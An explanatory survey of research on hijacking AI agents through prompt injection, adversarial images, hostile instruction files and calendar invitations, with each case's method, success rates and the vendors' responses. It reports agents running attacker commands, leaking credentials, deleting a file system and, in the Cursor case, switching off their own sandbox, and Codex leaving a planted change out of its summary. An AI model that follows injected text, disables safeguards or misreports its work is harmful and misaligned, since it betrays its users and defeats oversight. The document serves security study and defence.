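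*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive a screenshot together with a list of labelled elements. The model replies with some reasoning and a label, and the harness extracts the label and clicks on the matching element. This makes the attack harder, because the attacker controls only one picture, such as a product photo. An image optimised to make the model answer "3" is useless if the attacker's product appears as item 5 the next time the page loads.

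Their method, WebMirage, deals with this by rebuilding the page again and again during optimisation, with the picture in different positions and among different products. In simplified form, it looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{k,z}\left[-\log P\big(y_k \mid I(v+\delta,\,k,\,z)\big)\right]$$

Here $v$ is the original picture, $k$ is its position, $z$ is the set of pictures around it, and $I$ is the resulting screenshot. The target $y_k$ is the command that clicks on the attacker's item in that position, so it changes with the label. The quantity in brackets gets smaller as the model becomes more likely to output the command. The limit $\varepsilon$ was 16/255, so no colour value could change by more than about 6% of its range.

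Han and colleagues made the second improvement by studying the harness, which discards the reasoning that makes up most of the model's reply. They traced which words reach the browser and optimised only for those. This cut the average target from 88 tokens to fewer than 10 and raised the average success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

Han and colleagues evaluated WebMirage on 2,250 tasks across 13 public websites and a simulated shop. They used only tasks that the agent completed with the unaltered image and in which it chose a different item from the attacker's, so every success was a real change of behaviour. Averaged over four agent configurations, the browser clicked on the attacker's item at 91.9% of attacked steps. The strongest earlier method, Chameleon, reached 17.4%, though the researchers had to adapt it to their task and gave it a fixed label as its target. They also followed the tasks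 to the end with one of the agents. It selected the attacker's item in 90.0% of them, and in 86.9% it also completed the purchase, booking or choice of provider. The researchers swapped in the altered images within their own browser, so no real shop hosted them.

These numbers apply to a strong attacker. Han and colleagues had full access to the agents' code and the models' weights. The models were all openly available, and most were fairly small. The headline figure comes from page arrangements used during optimisation, although new arrangements lowered the success rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points. Success fell much further on unrelated models, where images optimised for another model worked only 4.5 to 24% of the time, compared with 81 to 94% on close relatives. Yang and colleagues note that attacks on pixels typically need access to a model's internals, which commercial systems don't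 give. This evidence suggests that altered images are mainly a concern for agents built on open-weight models. The agents WebMirage targeted chose from labelled elements, so the results may not carry over to agents that output pixel coordinates.

The attack is difficult to stop where it works. Three existing defences for agents lowered its success rate by at most 5.4 percentage points, probably because they check for injected text, inconsistent captions or risky actions, and here the agent only clicks on a product. Compressing the images left the success rate at 75.2%. Giving the elements random labels reduced it from 93.8% to 11.7% on the retail tasks, but the agents completed only 15.9% of those tasks even without an attack.

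### Why a harmful step can look like part of the task

A model may well refuse an instruction that openly conflicts with what its user wants, so attackers try to avoid the conflict. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, calls one such technique "intent collision". The abstract of his conference talk, *PleaseFix* (2026), describes it as a universal way to exploit browser agents but does not define it. Intelligibberish's *Your AI Browser Can Steal Your Passwords via a Calendar Invite* (2026), a blog post about Zenity's research, explains it as the AI merging the user's harmless request with the attacker's instructions.

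In the calendar example, the user asks the agent to accept a meeting, which requires reading the invitation. If the invitation contains further steps, they can appear to be part of accepting it, so the agent can follow the attacker's instructions while treating them as part of the user's task. Bargury calls the technique "universal", but a conference abstract is weak evidence that it works on every agent. The underlying problem extends beyond Zenity's research, and other researchers have described it in more detail.

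*WebTrap* (2026) describes an attack that merges the attacker's goal with the user's task in stages. The first text the agent reads contains nothing harmful and looks like a hint about where to go next on the site. Later text presents the attacker's goal as something the agent must finish before it can return to the user's task. The agent is meant to complete both in turn, so the user still gets the result they asked for and has less reason to investigate.

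Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, study attacks that use the persuasion familiar from scams on people. They distinguish five types:

- imitation of a trusted party
- urgency
- social proof, such as a claim that most users have already done the same
- promised rewards
- steps built into an existing workflow

They also rate how well the harmful action fits the user's goal. It may contradict the goal, as when the user only wants to read reviews and the agent downloads software. At the other extreme, a flight booking legitimately requires personal details. The difficult cases lie between the two, such as a survey that also asks for a bank card number. To complete the form, the agent must decide whether the extra field belongs there, and it probably can't tell from the user's request. Wu and colleagues propose separately checking, before each unsafe action, whether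 the page and the action are consistent with that request.

Even without an attacker, agents may be inclined to continue a task when they should stop. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) found in *Just Do It!?* that computer-use agents consistently show "blind goal-directedness", a bias to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. An attacker can exploit this bias by presenting a harmful step as the only way to finish the task.

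Another method is to split the harmful goal into a sequence of harmless-looking steps, each a prerequisite for the next. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this method in StepJack, a 2026 benchmark by Zhan, Rafiey and colleagues. An agent might create a file in one step, add to it in another and run it in a third. A safeguard that examines each step separately may approve all of them, because the steps are harmful only in combination.

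Splitting an attack into steps also has a drawback for the attacker, since every step has to work. If an attack needs five steps and the agent takes each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it completes all five about 59% of the time. Rong and colleagues re-tested StepJack's method and found it fairly weak. About 29 to 35% of attempts failed at the planning stage because the method produced no usable attack text. Against GPT-5.4, it succeeded in 3.47% of 576 cases, and the agent completed the user's task in 55% of cases, compared with 86% under a simple one-step attack. In their view, the preparatory steps distract the agent from the user's task without leading it to the harmful step. Their test is not neutral, because they were promoting a rival attack, and their agent called software tools instead of operating a screen. Still, the results suggest that harmless-looking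 steps are not enough if they are unrelated to the user's task.

### Why clicks are hard to check

A structured tool call that sends an email includes the recipient's address, so a simple rule can check it against the user's contacts. If the agent clicks "Send" instead, the action specifies only a position on the screen. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Visual Confused Deputy* that conventional access controls can't interpret such a click without the screenshot.

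A click may not do what the screenshot suggests it will. The model can misjudge where a button is, and the screen can change between the screenshot and the click. For example, a notification might appear under the cursor, or a page might finish loading and shift its contents down. The risk is presumably greater when the model returns several actions at once, since the later clicks rely on a screen it hasn't seen. Liu and colleagues also demonstrate an attack in which the harness swaps the images of two buttons before the model sees them. This attack requires compromised agent software, which most threat models for hijacking exclude.

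Typing has the same weakness. A line of text that is harmless in a word processor may delete files in a terminal, and the keystrokes don't show which window will receive them. In the email trace at the start of this section, the harness applied the attacker's change by pressing Return.

Liu and colleagues tried to check clicks from outside the agent, using a program that separately examines the part of the screen under the click and the model's stated reason for clicking. It blocks the action if either seems dangerous. In 20 scenarios with neutral buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", checking the image alone caught none of the dangerous clicks, because the buttons look the same whatever they are for. Checking the stated reasons caught all of them, but these reasons openly described the harm, for instance as sending stolen credentials. The check would be much less useful if an agent had merged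 the attacker's goal with the user's, because it would probably describe the same click as an ordinary part of its task. In another set of scenarios, the program blocked a legitimate "Send" and a deletion that the user had asked for. Liu and colleagues regard such errors as unavoidable for a check that examines only the click.

*Tactile* (2026) describes a layer between the agent and the desktop that can restore some of the missing information. It lets the agent choose a named object, such as a particular button, instead of a position on the screen. The layer also records what the agent saw, selected and did, then checks for evidence that the action worked. A developer or a safeguard can inspect this record. The agent still falls back on the image when no reliable description is available, and a name doesn't show whether an object is trustworthy, since an attacker can label a fake button.

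Seip and colleagues' SA-CUA checks who controls the part of the screen the agent clicks on. It blocks clicking and typing in any region whose content a stranger could have written, which stops the agent from pressing an attacker's button. This rule does not stop the agent from using a genuine "Send" button to email the wrong person, because that button is in a trusted part of the screen. So the agent must also verify any recipient's address that came from untrusted content against an independent source before using it.

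## What have researchers made desktop agents do?

In October 2024, a few days after Anthropic released its computer-use beta, the security researcher Johann Rehberger made it install remote-control software on the machine it was operating. He and others have since made several more agents compromise the computers they run on, nearly always the researchers' own test machines.

### A web page that takes over the machine

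Rehberger prepared his attack much as an intruder would. He set up a command-and-control server, made a Linux program that connects any computer running it to that server, and put the program on a website. His target was Claude Computer Use, then running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a command line as well as screen controls. Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*, a post on Rehberger's own blog, gives the sequence:

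1. Rehberger, playing the user, asked Claude to visit a web page. Claude opened Firefox and entered the address.
2. The page contained visible text addressed to the agent. An early version got Claude to run a command at the first try, but versions that told it to download the program through the command line failed, because Claude objected to the untrusted address.
3. Rehberger replaced the text with a short, plain request that used the browser instead. Claude clicked the link and downloaded the program.
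4. Claude couldn't find the file in the folder where it first looked, so it searched for it from the command line.
5. Linux does not run a downloaded program until someone marks the file as executable. Claude changed the permission and started the program.
6. The machine connected to Rehberger's server, and he could then give it commands from there.

The page contained only instructions to download the file and launch it. Claude searched for the file and changed its permissions without being told to, so Rehberger did not need to know where the browser saved its files or how Linux would treat them. Users want agents to solve small problems like these, but the same ability saves an attacker a good deal of preparation.

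Claude's objection in the second step was more to the method than to the result, since it refused to download a program from an unknown address by running a command but did download one by clicking a link. Perhaps its training had covered suspicious commands better than suspicious links, though one case isn't enough to establish that.

Rehberger considers this a design problem common to such agents and notes that Anthropic's documentation already warned about it. He does not say how many runs the final page needed. He also sent the agent to the hostile page himself, whereas a real attacker would have to lure it there, such as through a search result or a link in a document.

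### A document that deletes the file system

The security company HiddenLayer attacked the same product through a PDF. *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024) describes the attack, which used the Linux container that Anthropic supplied, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. The user asks Claude to open a PDF in the home folder and follow its instructions to set up some software. The PDF also contains an attacker's instruction to delete every file on the system.

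Claude recognised the first version as dangerous and stopped. Martin then disguised the command and misled Claude about the circumstances. This time Claude extracted the text from the PDF, ran the command and deleted the whole file system.

In Rehberger's test the user only wanted to see a page, but Martin's user told Claude to follow the document. Claude could not ignore every instruction in the PDF to protect the user, because some were part of the task. It had to judge which ones belonged to a software installation, which is much harder when a command is disguised.

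The damage stayed inside the container, which a user can recreate, so the isolation would have protected the user's real files. The attack also requires the victim to download the document and then ask an agent to carry out its instructions. HiddenLayer's post ends by recommending a product the company sells to detect such injections.

Both researchers succeeded only after revising an attack that Claude had resisted. A test that used only Martin's first document would have recorded Claude as safe. CAISI's testers found the same problem on a larger scale when they wrote new attacks for one model.

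### A scam for people, adapted to agents

Criminals use a trick called ClickFix to make people infect their own computers. A web page, often on a trusted site the criminals have hacked, displays a false message that something needs repair or that visitors must prove they are human. When a visitor clicks a button, a script copies a command to the clipboard. The page then shows instructions for opening a terminal, pasting the command and pressing Return.

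Rehberger built a version of ClickFix for agents and presented it at a workshop in San Francisco on 15 May 2025. In Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix*, a computer-use agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet visits his page and clicks a button. It finds the terminal's icon on the screen, opens the terminal, pastes the clipboard's contents and presses Return. The command fetches a script from Rehberger's website and runs it.

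The agent may run such a command without having read it, because the script copies it directly to the clipboard and the text doesn't have to appear on the page. A filter that checks screenshots for dangerous commands might also miss it until the agent pastes it. In another variant, Rehberger displayed the command openly and asked the agent to type it, which he says also worked well.

Claude sometimes refused. Rehberger suspects that it mistook the page for a human-verification test, which it has learned to hand back to the user. The refusals almost disappeared after he changed some of the page's wording. According to Embrace The Red, "pretty much all" of the variants worked, but the post doesn't include the number of runs or any response from Anthropic. Rehberger recorded the demonstration before Claude 4 came out.

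He recommends isolating the machine, restricting its network connections and monitoring it. Isolation alone may not be enough, because an isolated machine can still hold passwords, access keys or source code.

### The same page against a different agent

OpenHands is a coding agent from All Hands AI that can browse the web and run commands. In Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, published in August 2025, Rehberger reused his October 2024 page and changed only the program it offered. He asked OpenHands only to load the page. OpenHands downloaded and ran the program, which connected the machine to his server. A simplified test of the ClickFix page also worked on the first try, with OpenHands pasting the command into its terminal tool.

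An attacker who can reuse a page on another company's agent has much less work to do. However, Rehberger does not name the model behind OpenHands. If it was also a Claude model, the two products may have shared the same weakness, and the result would be little evidence of how well the page works on other models.

Rehberger reported the problem privately to All Hands AI on 13 March 2025. The company acknowledged it at the end of the month, after he had followed up twice, but did not answer in June, and he published on 10 August. The company already advised users to run the local version in a sandbox, which limits the damage but leaves everything inside the sandbox exposed. Rehberger suggested that OpenHands also ask the user before running commands or moving between websites.

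Once again he chose the page the agent visited. He argues that coding agents often look things up online or read bug reports written by strangers, and so could reach hostile text on their own. That seems likely, but he didn't test it here.

### What Ethiack's work adds

Ethiack, which sells automated security testing, also describes these attacks on its blog. Rehberger's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs* (2026) summarizes a talk he gave in Lisbon in September 2025, so it does not independently confirm his results.

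The talk also covered GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Instructions that Rehberger hid in source code comments made Copilot change its own settings so that later commands ran without the user's approval. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, patched this in August 2025. He also showed that Copilot and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could change each other's settings without asking anyone. Rehberger thinks this is hard to fix because each company typically cares only about its own agent.

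Ethiack's *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* describes the company's own experiment in attacking OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer. Ethiack installed a copy and gave its address, but no inside information, to Hackian, the company's automated AI tester. In about 1 hour and 40 minutes, Hackian found a way to take over the account and run code on the machine after a single click by the victim.

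The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a similar flaw, possibly the same one, which researchers at the company DepthFirst discovered in late January 2026. A malicious website could steal the token that identifies the user to OpenClaw and then take full control of the software that directs the agent. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, shortly before the details became public.

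The agent's software accepts an attacker with a stolen token as the user, so the attacker does not have to plant any text or trick a model. An ordinary software update prevented this, whereas training the model to resist injections would not have.

### The hostile file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 several news sites reported that a downloaded text file could hijack coding agents. Their source was Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, which Gal Weizman and Omer Samet published on 22 October. They describe a real attack that their company blocked, then their own demonstrations.

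Forever sells software that monitors AI agents. On a customer's computer, the software stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, a JavaScript package already known to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from a file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. Developers use files with this name to tell coding agents how to work in a project, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads them when it starts. This file targeted Codex and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines.

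The agent had therefore begun to follow an outsider's instruction on a machine in normal use. This was a real attack, but Forever Security says it blocked the installation before any code ran.

Nobody knows how the file reached the folder. Forever claims in the full title of its report that attackers are dropping such files there "From the Web", but the company has shown only that this is possible, by building a page that saves an AGENTS.md file to a visitor's computer without a click. The security engineer Marc David points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) that the real attacker may not have used this route. He also reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the page and received a harmless file. Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such files without asking by default, though they show a notification. Brave asked for approval.

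It is also unclear what the package would have done to the customer. Marc David says function-color belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file relied on a macOS component.

Weizman and Samet then ran the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine. When they opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and installed the package. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports a success rate of more than 90%. Most of these runs used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once. The changed settings apply to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions would run the attacker's command in any project.

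The attack works only if the user starts the agent in Downloads and has worked there before, since Codex follows these files only in trusted folders. People sometimes start agents there, for example to tidy the folder. Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, but that figure doesn't measure how often they do it or how many have a hostile file there.

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own file and found the agent much harder to fool. In about half of their tests, the agent changed a setting so that its requests to Anthropic's model went to a server the researchers controlled. Those requests carry the user's login token. The researchers reused one of these tokens to take over the account without running any code on the victim's machine. In about a fifth of the tests, they also ran code during the same session.

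The two tests used different files with different goals, so their success rates don't show that Codex is nearly twice as vulnerable. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) adds that Forever's report is partly advertising and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. They have a point. A model that obeys a comment on a web page mistakes data for an instruction, but AGENTS.md is an instruction file, and the problem is that an attacker wrote it. The developers could still have the harness ask for approval before it loads an instruction file from Downloads, as operating systems do before they run a downloaded program.

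### Earlier attacks through instruction files

Other companies had already shown that a hostile AGENTS.md could redirect a coding agent, although Forever calls this a new kind of attack. In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, NVIDIA's security testers used a malicious software library to write the file while Codex's environment was being set up. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the user's program and left the change out of its summary.

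OpenAI acknowledged NVIDIA's report but concluded that the attack adds little to the risk of using a compromised library. That conclusion is reasonable for NVIDIA's case, where the attacker's code was already running, but it would be a poor answer to Forever's case, where the attacker starts with only a text file.

Prompt Security's *When your repo starts talking* describes another demonstration, in which a developer opens a software project in the code editor VS Code and the project's AGENTS.md file makes the editor's assistant email out internal data. Forever goes further, with a hostile file on a real customer's machine and a way to deliver one to people who have not downloaded a project.

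### An agent that switched off its own sandbox

A week after the Downloads report, Forever published tests of the browsers built into five coding tools. The test of Cursor, an AI code editor, involved a hijack. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), a web page showed the developer a harmless-looking button and hid a command for the agent. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer approved it with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so.

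In the test, the command only opened Calculator, but an attacker could have launched anything with the developer's full privileges. The attack depends on the model and doesn't work every time. Forever reported the flaw on 10 September 2026, and Cursor fixed it on 1 October without replying to the researchers.

In October 2024, Claude got past ordinary obstacles such as a misplaced file and a missing permission without help. The agent in Cursor treated a safeguard as another obstacle to get past. *Just Do It!?* found a similar tendency in computer-use agents with no attacker present. This tendency makes a sandbox much less useful if the agent can turn it off.

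The other four tools had conventional flaws in their browsers. Copilot could display a false web address. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, the agent offered the developer a link to a local file. If the developer opened it, the file could read the rest of the disk, because the limits on local files were incomplete or, in Codex, missing.

Anthropic declined Forever's report of 23 July but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. Microsoft also declined. Both Anthropic and Microsoft pointed to the prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project. Weizman says this prompt protects nobody, because the tools are unusable until the developer agrees. OpenAI had not replied by 29 October, when the flaws in Codex and VS Code were still unfixed.

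### Attacks without hostile text

In another 2026 experiment, agents ran outsiders' code after reading only the genuine documentation of well-known companies. Many software companies now publish a file called llms.txt, which summarises their documentation for AI agents. Researchers at Pandex looked for llms.txt files that named software packages or web addresses nobody had registered. They registered some of those packages and addresses and supplied harmless programs that reported back when an agent ran them.

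Researchers asked agents to build a small project from a vendor's documentation. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that the models it calls GPT-5 Luna and Sol ran a planted program at least 90% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort. Agents at real companies also ran it. In one case, someone else had already used the method with real malware.

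Published accounts disagree about the scale of the problem. Tom's Hardware reports 237 faulty references in 8,565 files, while TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* gives 8,265 files and 120 affected domains. The experiment is a borderline case of hijacking because the agents ran an outsider's program, but the outsider wrote none of the text they read. A person who copied the same line from the documentation would have installed the same program, though they might have noticed that the package was new.

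An attacker can also send commands through the channel the user uses to instruct the agent. Claude Dispatch lets people assign work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which runs commands on their computer. In November 2026, Weizman showed in *ThisBash Escape* that a malicious browser extension able to control the Claude website could use Dispatch to run code on the user's computer. It could also reach a different computer signed in to the same account, so an extension on an employee's home computer might run code on a work laptop.

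Most threat models for hijacking exclude an attacker who already has a malicious extension in the victim's browser. The agent receives the attacker's order as a message from its user, so it has little basis for treating it as suspect. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman says other Claude features share its design.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Agent and model | What the user did | Reported success | Developer's response |
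|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZombAIs, October 2024 | Claude Computer Use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Asked it to visit a page | One success, after earlier versions failed | None beyond existing warnings |
| HiddenLayer's PDF, October 2024 | Claude Computer Use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Asked it to follow a document | One success, after one refusal | None beyond existing warnings |
| AI ClickFix, May 2025 | Computer-use agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sent it to a page | Refusals rare, no count | None reported |
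| OpenHands, August 2025 | OpenHands, model not named | Asked it to load a page | One success with each of two pages | Acknowledged, no fix reported |
| AGENTS.md tests, October 2026 | Codex and Claude Code, models not named | Started the agent in a folder with a hostile file | Over 90% and about 50% | None reported |
| Cursor's browser, October 2026 | Cursor, model not named | Approved a command | Works some of the time | Patched |
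| Faulty documentation, 2026 | Several agents and models | Asked for a project built from a vendor's documentation | 30% to over 90% | None reported |

The four cases from 2024 and 2025 give no success rate. Three rest on single successes, and Rehberger published no count for ClickFix. Experts carried out all four attacks and could revise them and try again. A single success shows that an attack is possible but not how often it works, and researchers have little reason to publish a page that an agent ignored. The later percentages are better evidence because they come from repeated runs, but they measure only what happens once the agent encounters the hostile content, not how often users run into it.

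For a benchmark called ReadSecBench, researchers inserted a malicious step into 500 README files, the setup guides that come with software projects. In this test, agents sent sensitive data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases, according to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026). The programming language and the position of the malicious step made little difference. Fifteen people each reviewed three of the files, and none identified the malicious instructions, so supervision by the user would probably not have helped much, even if the user had read the file first.

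Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are out of date, and none of these accounts describes repeating the 2024 attacks on a current model, so Rehberger's original page might fail today. The tests from 2026 show that newer agents can still be hijacked, but those tests mostly used other routes, such as instruction files and documentation that an agent has good reason to follow.

In nearly all of the successful attacks, the harmful step was running a command, even when a click came first. Claude downloaded Rehberger's program through the browser but used the command line to find it and make it executable. In the ClickFix case, the agent used the graphical interface only to reach a terminal. These demonstrations are therefore good evidence of what an attacker could do with an agent that can run commands, but much weaker evidence for agents limited to clicking and typing inside applications.

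## What have researchers made browser agents do?

Most of the desktop attacks ended with a command running on the user's machine. A browser agent may have no command line, but it can often reach sites where its user is logged in, such as email, cloud storage and an employer's systems. Since 2025, researchers have shown how much harm an agent can do just by visiting those sites.

### Why logging in raises the stakes

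When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The site treats any request carrying that cookie as the user's own. A browser with twenty open tabs may hold login cookies for twenty sites, so it needs a way to stop a page from one site from using another site's cookies.

The main barrier is the same-origin policy, which browsers have enforced since the mid-1990s. It prevents code from one origin from reading another origin's pages. An origin is roughly one website (strictly, a combination of protocol, domain and port).

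The same-origin policy does not stop a malicious page from sending a request to another site. In an attack called cross-site request forgery, the page could submit a hidden form to the user's bank, for instance, and the browser would attach the bank's cookie. Web developers learned to prevent this by putting a secret token in their own sites' forms and rejecting any request without one. The malicious page can't supply the token, because the policy keeps it from reading the bank's page.

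Neither protection stops a browser agent. The agent opens the bank's page as the user would, so the form it submits already contains the token. It can also read the user's other tabs, because the policy restricts only the code inside web pages. Text on one site can therefore make the agent act on any other site where the user is logged in.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) divides such attacks into four flows of data:

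- Untrusted text enters the agent's conversation.
- Private data enters the conversation from a logged-in site.
- The agent uses the conversation to change something on a site.
- The agent sends data from the conversation to somewhere the attacker can see it.

The first flow alone can make an agent misinform its user. To steal data from another site, the attacker needs the first, second and fourth, so blocking any one of them would stop the theft. The fourth is especially hard to block because just opening a web page can send data. If the agent includes the stolen text in the page's address, the attacker can read it in the server's records.

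The security company Trail of Bits tested several browser agents. In one attack, an Instagram direct message made the agent leak contact names or message snippets when the user asked for a summary. In another, the agent silently logged the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information. The company does not name the products because their developers declined to coordinate disclosure, so outsiders cannot check whether the developers have fixed the flaws.

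Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would record every origin whose content the agent has read in a session. An agent that has read nothing could contact any site, and one that has read a single origin could contact only that origin. After reading two or more, it could make no requests at all, since nobody can tell which origin influenced the model. This would block most of the attacks in this section, but it would also block tasks people want a browser agent to do, such as reading a flight confirmation in the user's email and entering the flight in a calendar on another site.

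### A Reddit comment that led to the user's email

In July 2025, the browser company Brave examined Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe an attack that crosses three websites:

1. The user opens a Reddit post and asks Comet to summarise the page. One comment contains instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag.
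2. Comet opens the user's Perplexity account page and finds their email address.
3. It begins a new login with that address, so Perplexity emails the user a one-time password.
4. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the password.
5. It posts the address and the password as a reply to the Reddit comment. The attacker can now take over the Perplexity account.

A one-time password is supposed to prove that the person logging in can read the account holder's email. It gave no protection here because Comet could read that email too. Blocking connections to unfamiliar websites would not have helped either, because the stolen data left through Reddit, the site the user had chosen to visit.

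The user had asked only for a summary, which doesn't require access to email. Chaikin and Sahib therefore suggest separating the agent's more powerful abilities from ordinary browsing, so that a user can't switch them on by accident.

Perplexity acknowledged the report on 27 July, two days after receiving it, and released a first fix. Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested a later fix had worked, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Brave later added a note saying that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack and that it had reported the problem again.

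Brave was developing a competing agent, so it stood to gain from showing that Perplexity's was unsafe. Its timeline of the failed fixes is still useful evidence, because Perplexity had accepted the first report and acted on it. Sahib, Brave's security lead, also claims in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its Atlas browser, though this is Brave's account of its own influence. In October, after Brave had reported more flaws, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that its post did not make clear whether the affected companies had fixed them.

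### A calendar invitation that opened local files

On 3 March 2026, Zenity published PleaseFix, a family of attacks on browser agents. The name refers to ClickFix, the scam that Rehberger had already adapted for desktop agents. The first two attacks both begin with a disguised calendar invitation of the kind described earlier.

*PerplexedBrowser*, a post by Zenity Labs, describes an attack on Comet that starts with a meeting invitation. When the user asks Comet to accept it, the invitation sends Comet to the attacker's website, which presents the next steps as part of accepting. Comet opens the computer's folders, finds a file of credentials and reads it. It then sends the contents to the attacker by opening a web address that includes them. The researchers had put dummy credentials in the file.

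Like an ordinary browser, Comet could open local files, but it decided for itself when a task required them instead of waiting for the user to go to them. In one version of the attack, Comet showed a warning after it had sent the data. When the attack ran entirely in the background, Comet showed none. According to Zenity's summary, Comet recognised a problem but had no safe way to stop in time.

The researchers refined the invitation by sending drafts from one Google account to another and watching what Comet did with them, as many times as they liked. Zenity Labs says an invitation refined in this way works reliably on many ordinary requests and needs only one attempt against the real target, but the post gives no success rate. Xiong and colleagues assumed this kind of practice on a copy in their threat model, and it requires only access to the same product.

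Perplexity received the report on 22 October 2025, classified the flaw as critical, and changed the browser's code to block the agent from accessing local files. The first version of the block could be bypassed, and The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that Perplexity had to ship a second fix in February 2026. Zenity Labs confirmed on 13 February that the original attack no longer worked. Zenity's later overview, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, says its researchers got past the block twice in all. A block in code doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but the programmers still have to anticipate every route to the files.

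### The same invitation and a password manager

In September 2025, Perplexity announced a partnership with 1Password, whose software stores passwords in an encrypted vault. In a second post in the *PerplexedBrowser* series, Zenity Labs reports using a calendar invitation to reach a 1Password vault.

Opening a 1Password account on a new device requires both the account password and a long Secret Key that the company doesn't hold, which protects the vault well against a stranger who has stolen the password. But a user who had unlocked the 1Password browser extension could stay logged in for up to eight hours by default, and the extension would automatically sign the browser in to the 1Password website. Comet was already inside the browser, so it needed neither the password nor the key.

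In the first version, Comet searched the vault, revealed one login and sent it to the attacker. It then told the user that it had dealt with the meeting. In the second version, Comet changed the account's password to one the attacker had chosen, then sent the attacker the email address and the Secret Key. With all three, the attacker could take over the account. A second login factor, such as a code from the user's phone, would have prevented this takeover but not the first theft, because the user was already logged in.

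Zenity reported the attack to both companies on 3 November 2025. On 24 November, 1Password concluded that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product. The company has a fair argument, since its encryption and login worked as designed and the browser let an outsider direct a trusted session. On 30 January 2026, 1Password still published an advisory and added settings that disable automatic sign-in and request confirmation before the extension fills in a password. Perplexity responded on 13 February with better detection of injections, stricter confirmation of sensitive actions, and a setting that blocks the agent from chosen websites.

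According to Zenity Labs, either the site-blocking setting alone or 1Password's two settings together would have stopped the attack. All of them were off by default when Zenity published, so they protected only users who had turned them on.

### A game with real credentials as the prize

LayerX, another security company, tested one web page on six products in an experiment it calls BioShocking. The products were Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, and three smaller browsers, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. Researchers asked each agent to solve a puzzle on the page. The puzzle was designed to make the agent treat the steps that followed as part of a game. The last step led the agent to a GitHub repository where the user was logged in. According to LayerX, all six agents copied login credentials from the repository and passed them to the attacker.

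The credentials were a harmless text file that LayerX prepared. The user also had to visit the attacker's page and ask the agent to play, which is much less likely than asking it to accept a meeting. LayerX doesn't say how many times it ran the test on each product. The result is more useful as a comparison, because the researchers didn't need a different trick for each company's agent.

Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported the finding on 24 June, about eight months after LayerX first contacted most of the developers. According to LayerX, the responses were as follows:

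- OpenAI received a report on 30 October 2025 and fixed the problem.
- Perplexity received one on 20 October and closed it without acting.
- The developers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, whom LayerX contacted on 30 October, never replied.
- Anthropic received a report on 26 January 2026 and released a patch that failed.

These descriptions come from LayerX, and Mascellino's article includes no reply from the developers. LayerX sells browser security software and advertised it on its website beside Noa's summary of the attack, *New BioShocking attack manipulates AI browser into data theft* (2026). The company therefore has a reason to publicise attacks on all the well-known products at once, and little reason to publish a table of failed attacks.

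### Five products at Black Hat

Zenity presented its largest study on 5 August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The study covered five products and found more than 20 security issues, according to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*.

| Product | What Zenity made the agent do | Reported response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | Message every WhatsApp contact, have an Amazon order placed, give an outsider access to a private code repository | Acknowledged the WhatsApp and Amazon attacks and strengthened protections |
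| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | Send out the user's email, share their Google Drive, help take over three accounts | Closed both reports without a fix |
| Comet (Perplexity) | Read local files, open a 1Password vault, give an outsider control of the computer | Blocked local files, revised the block, added optional settings |
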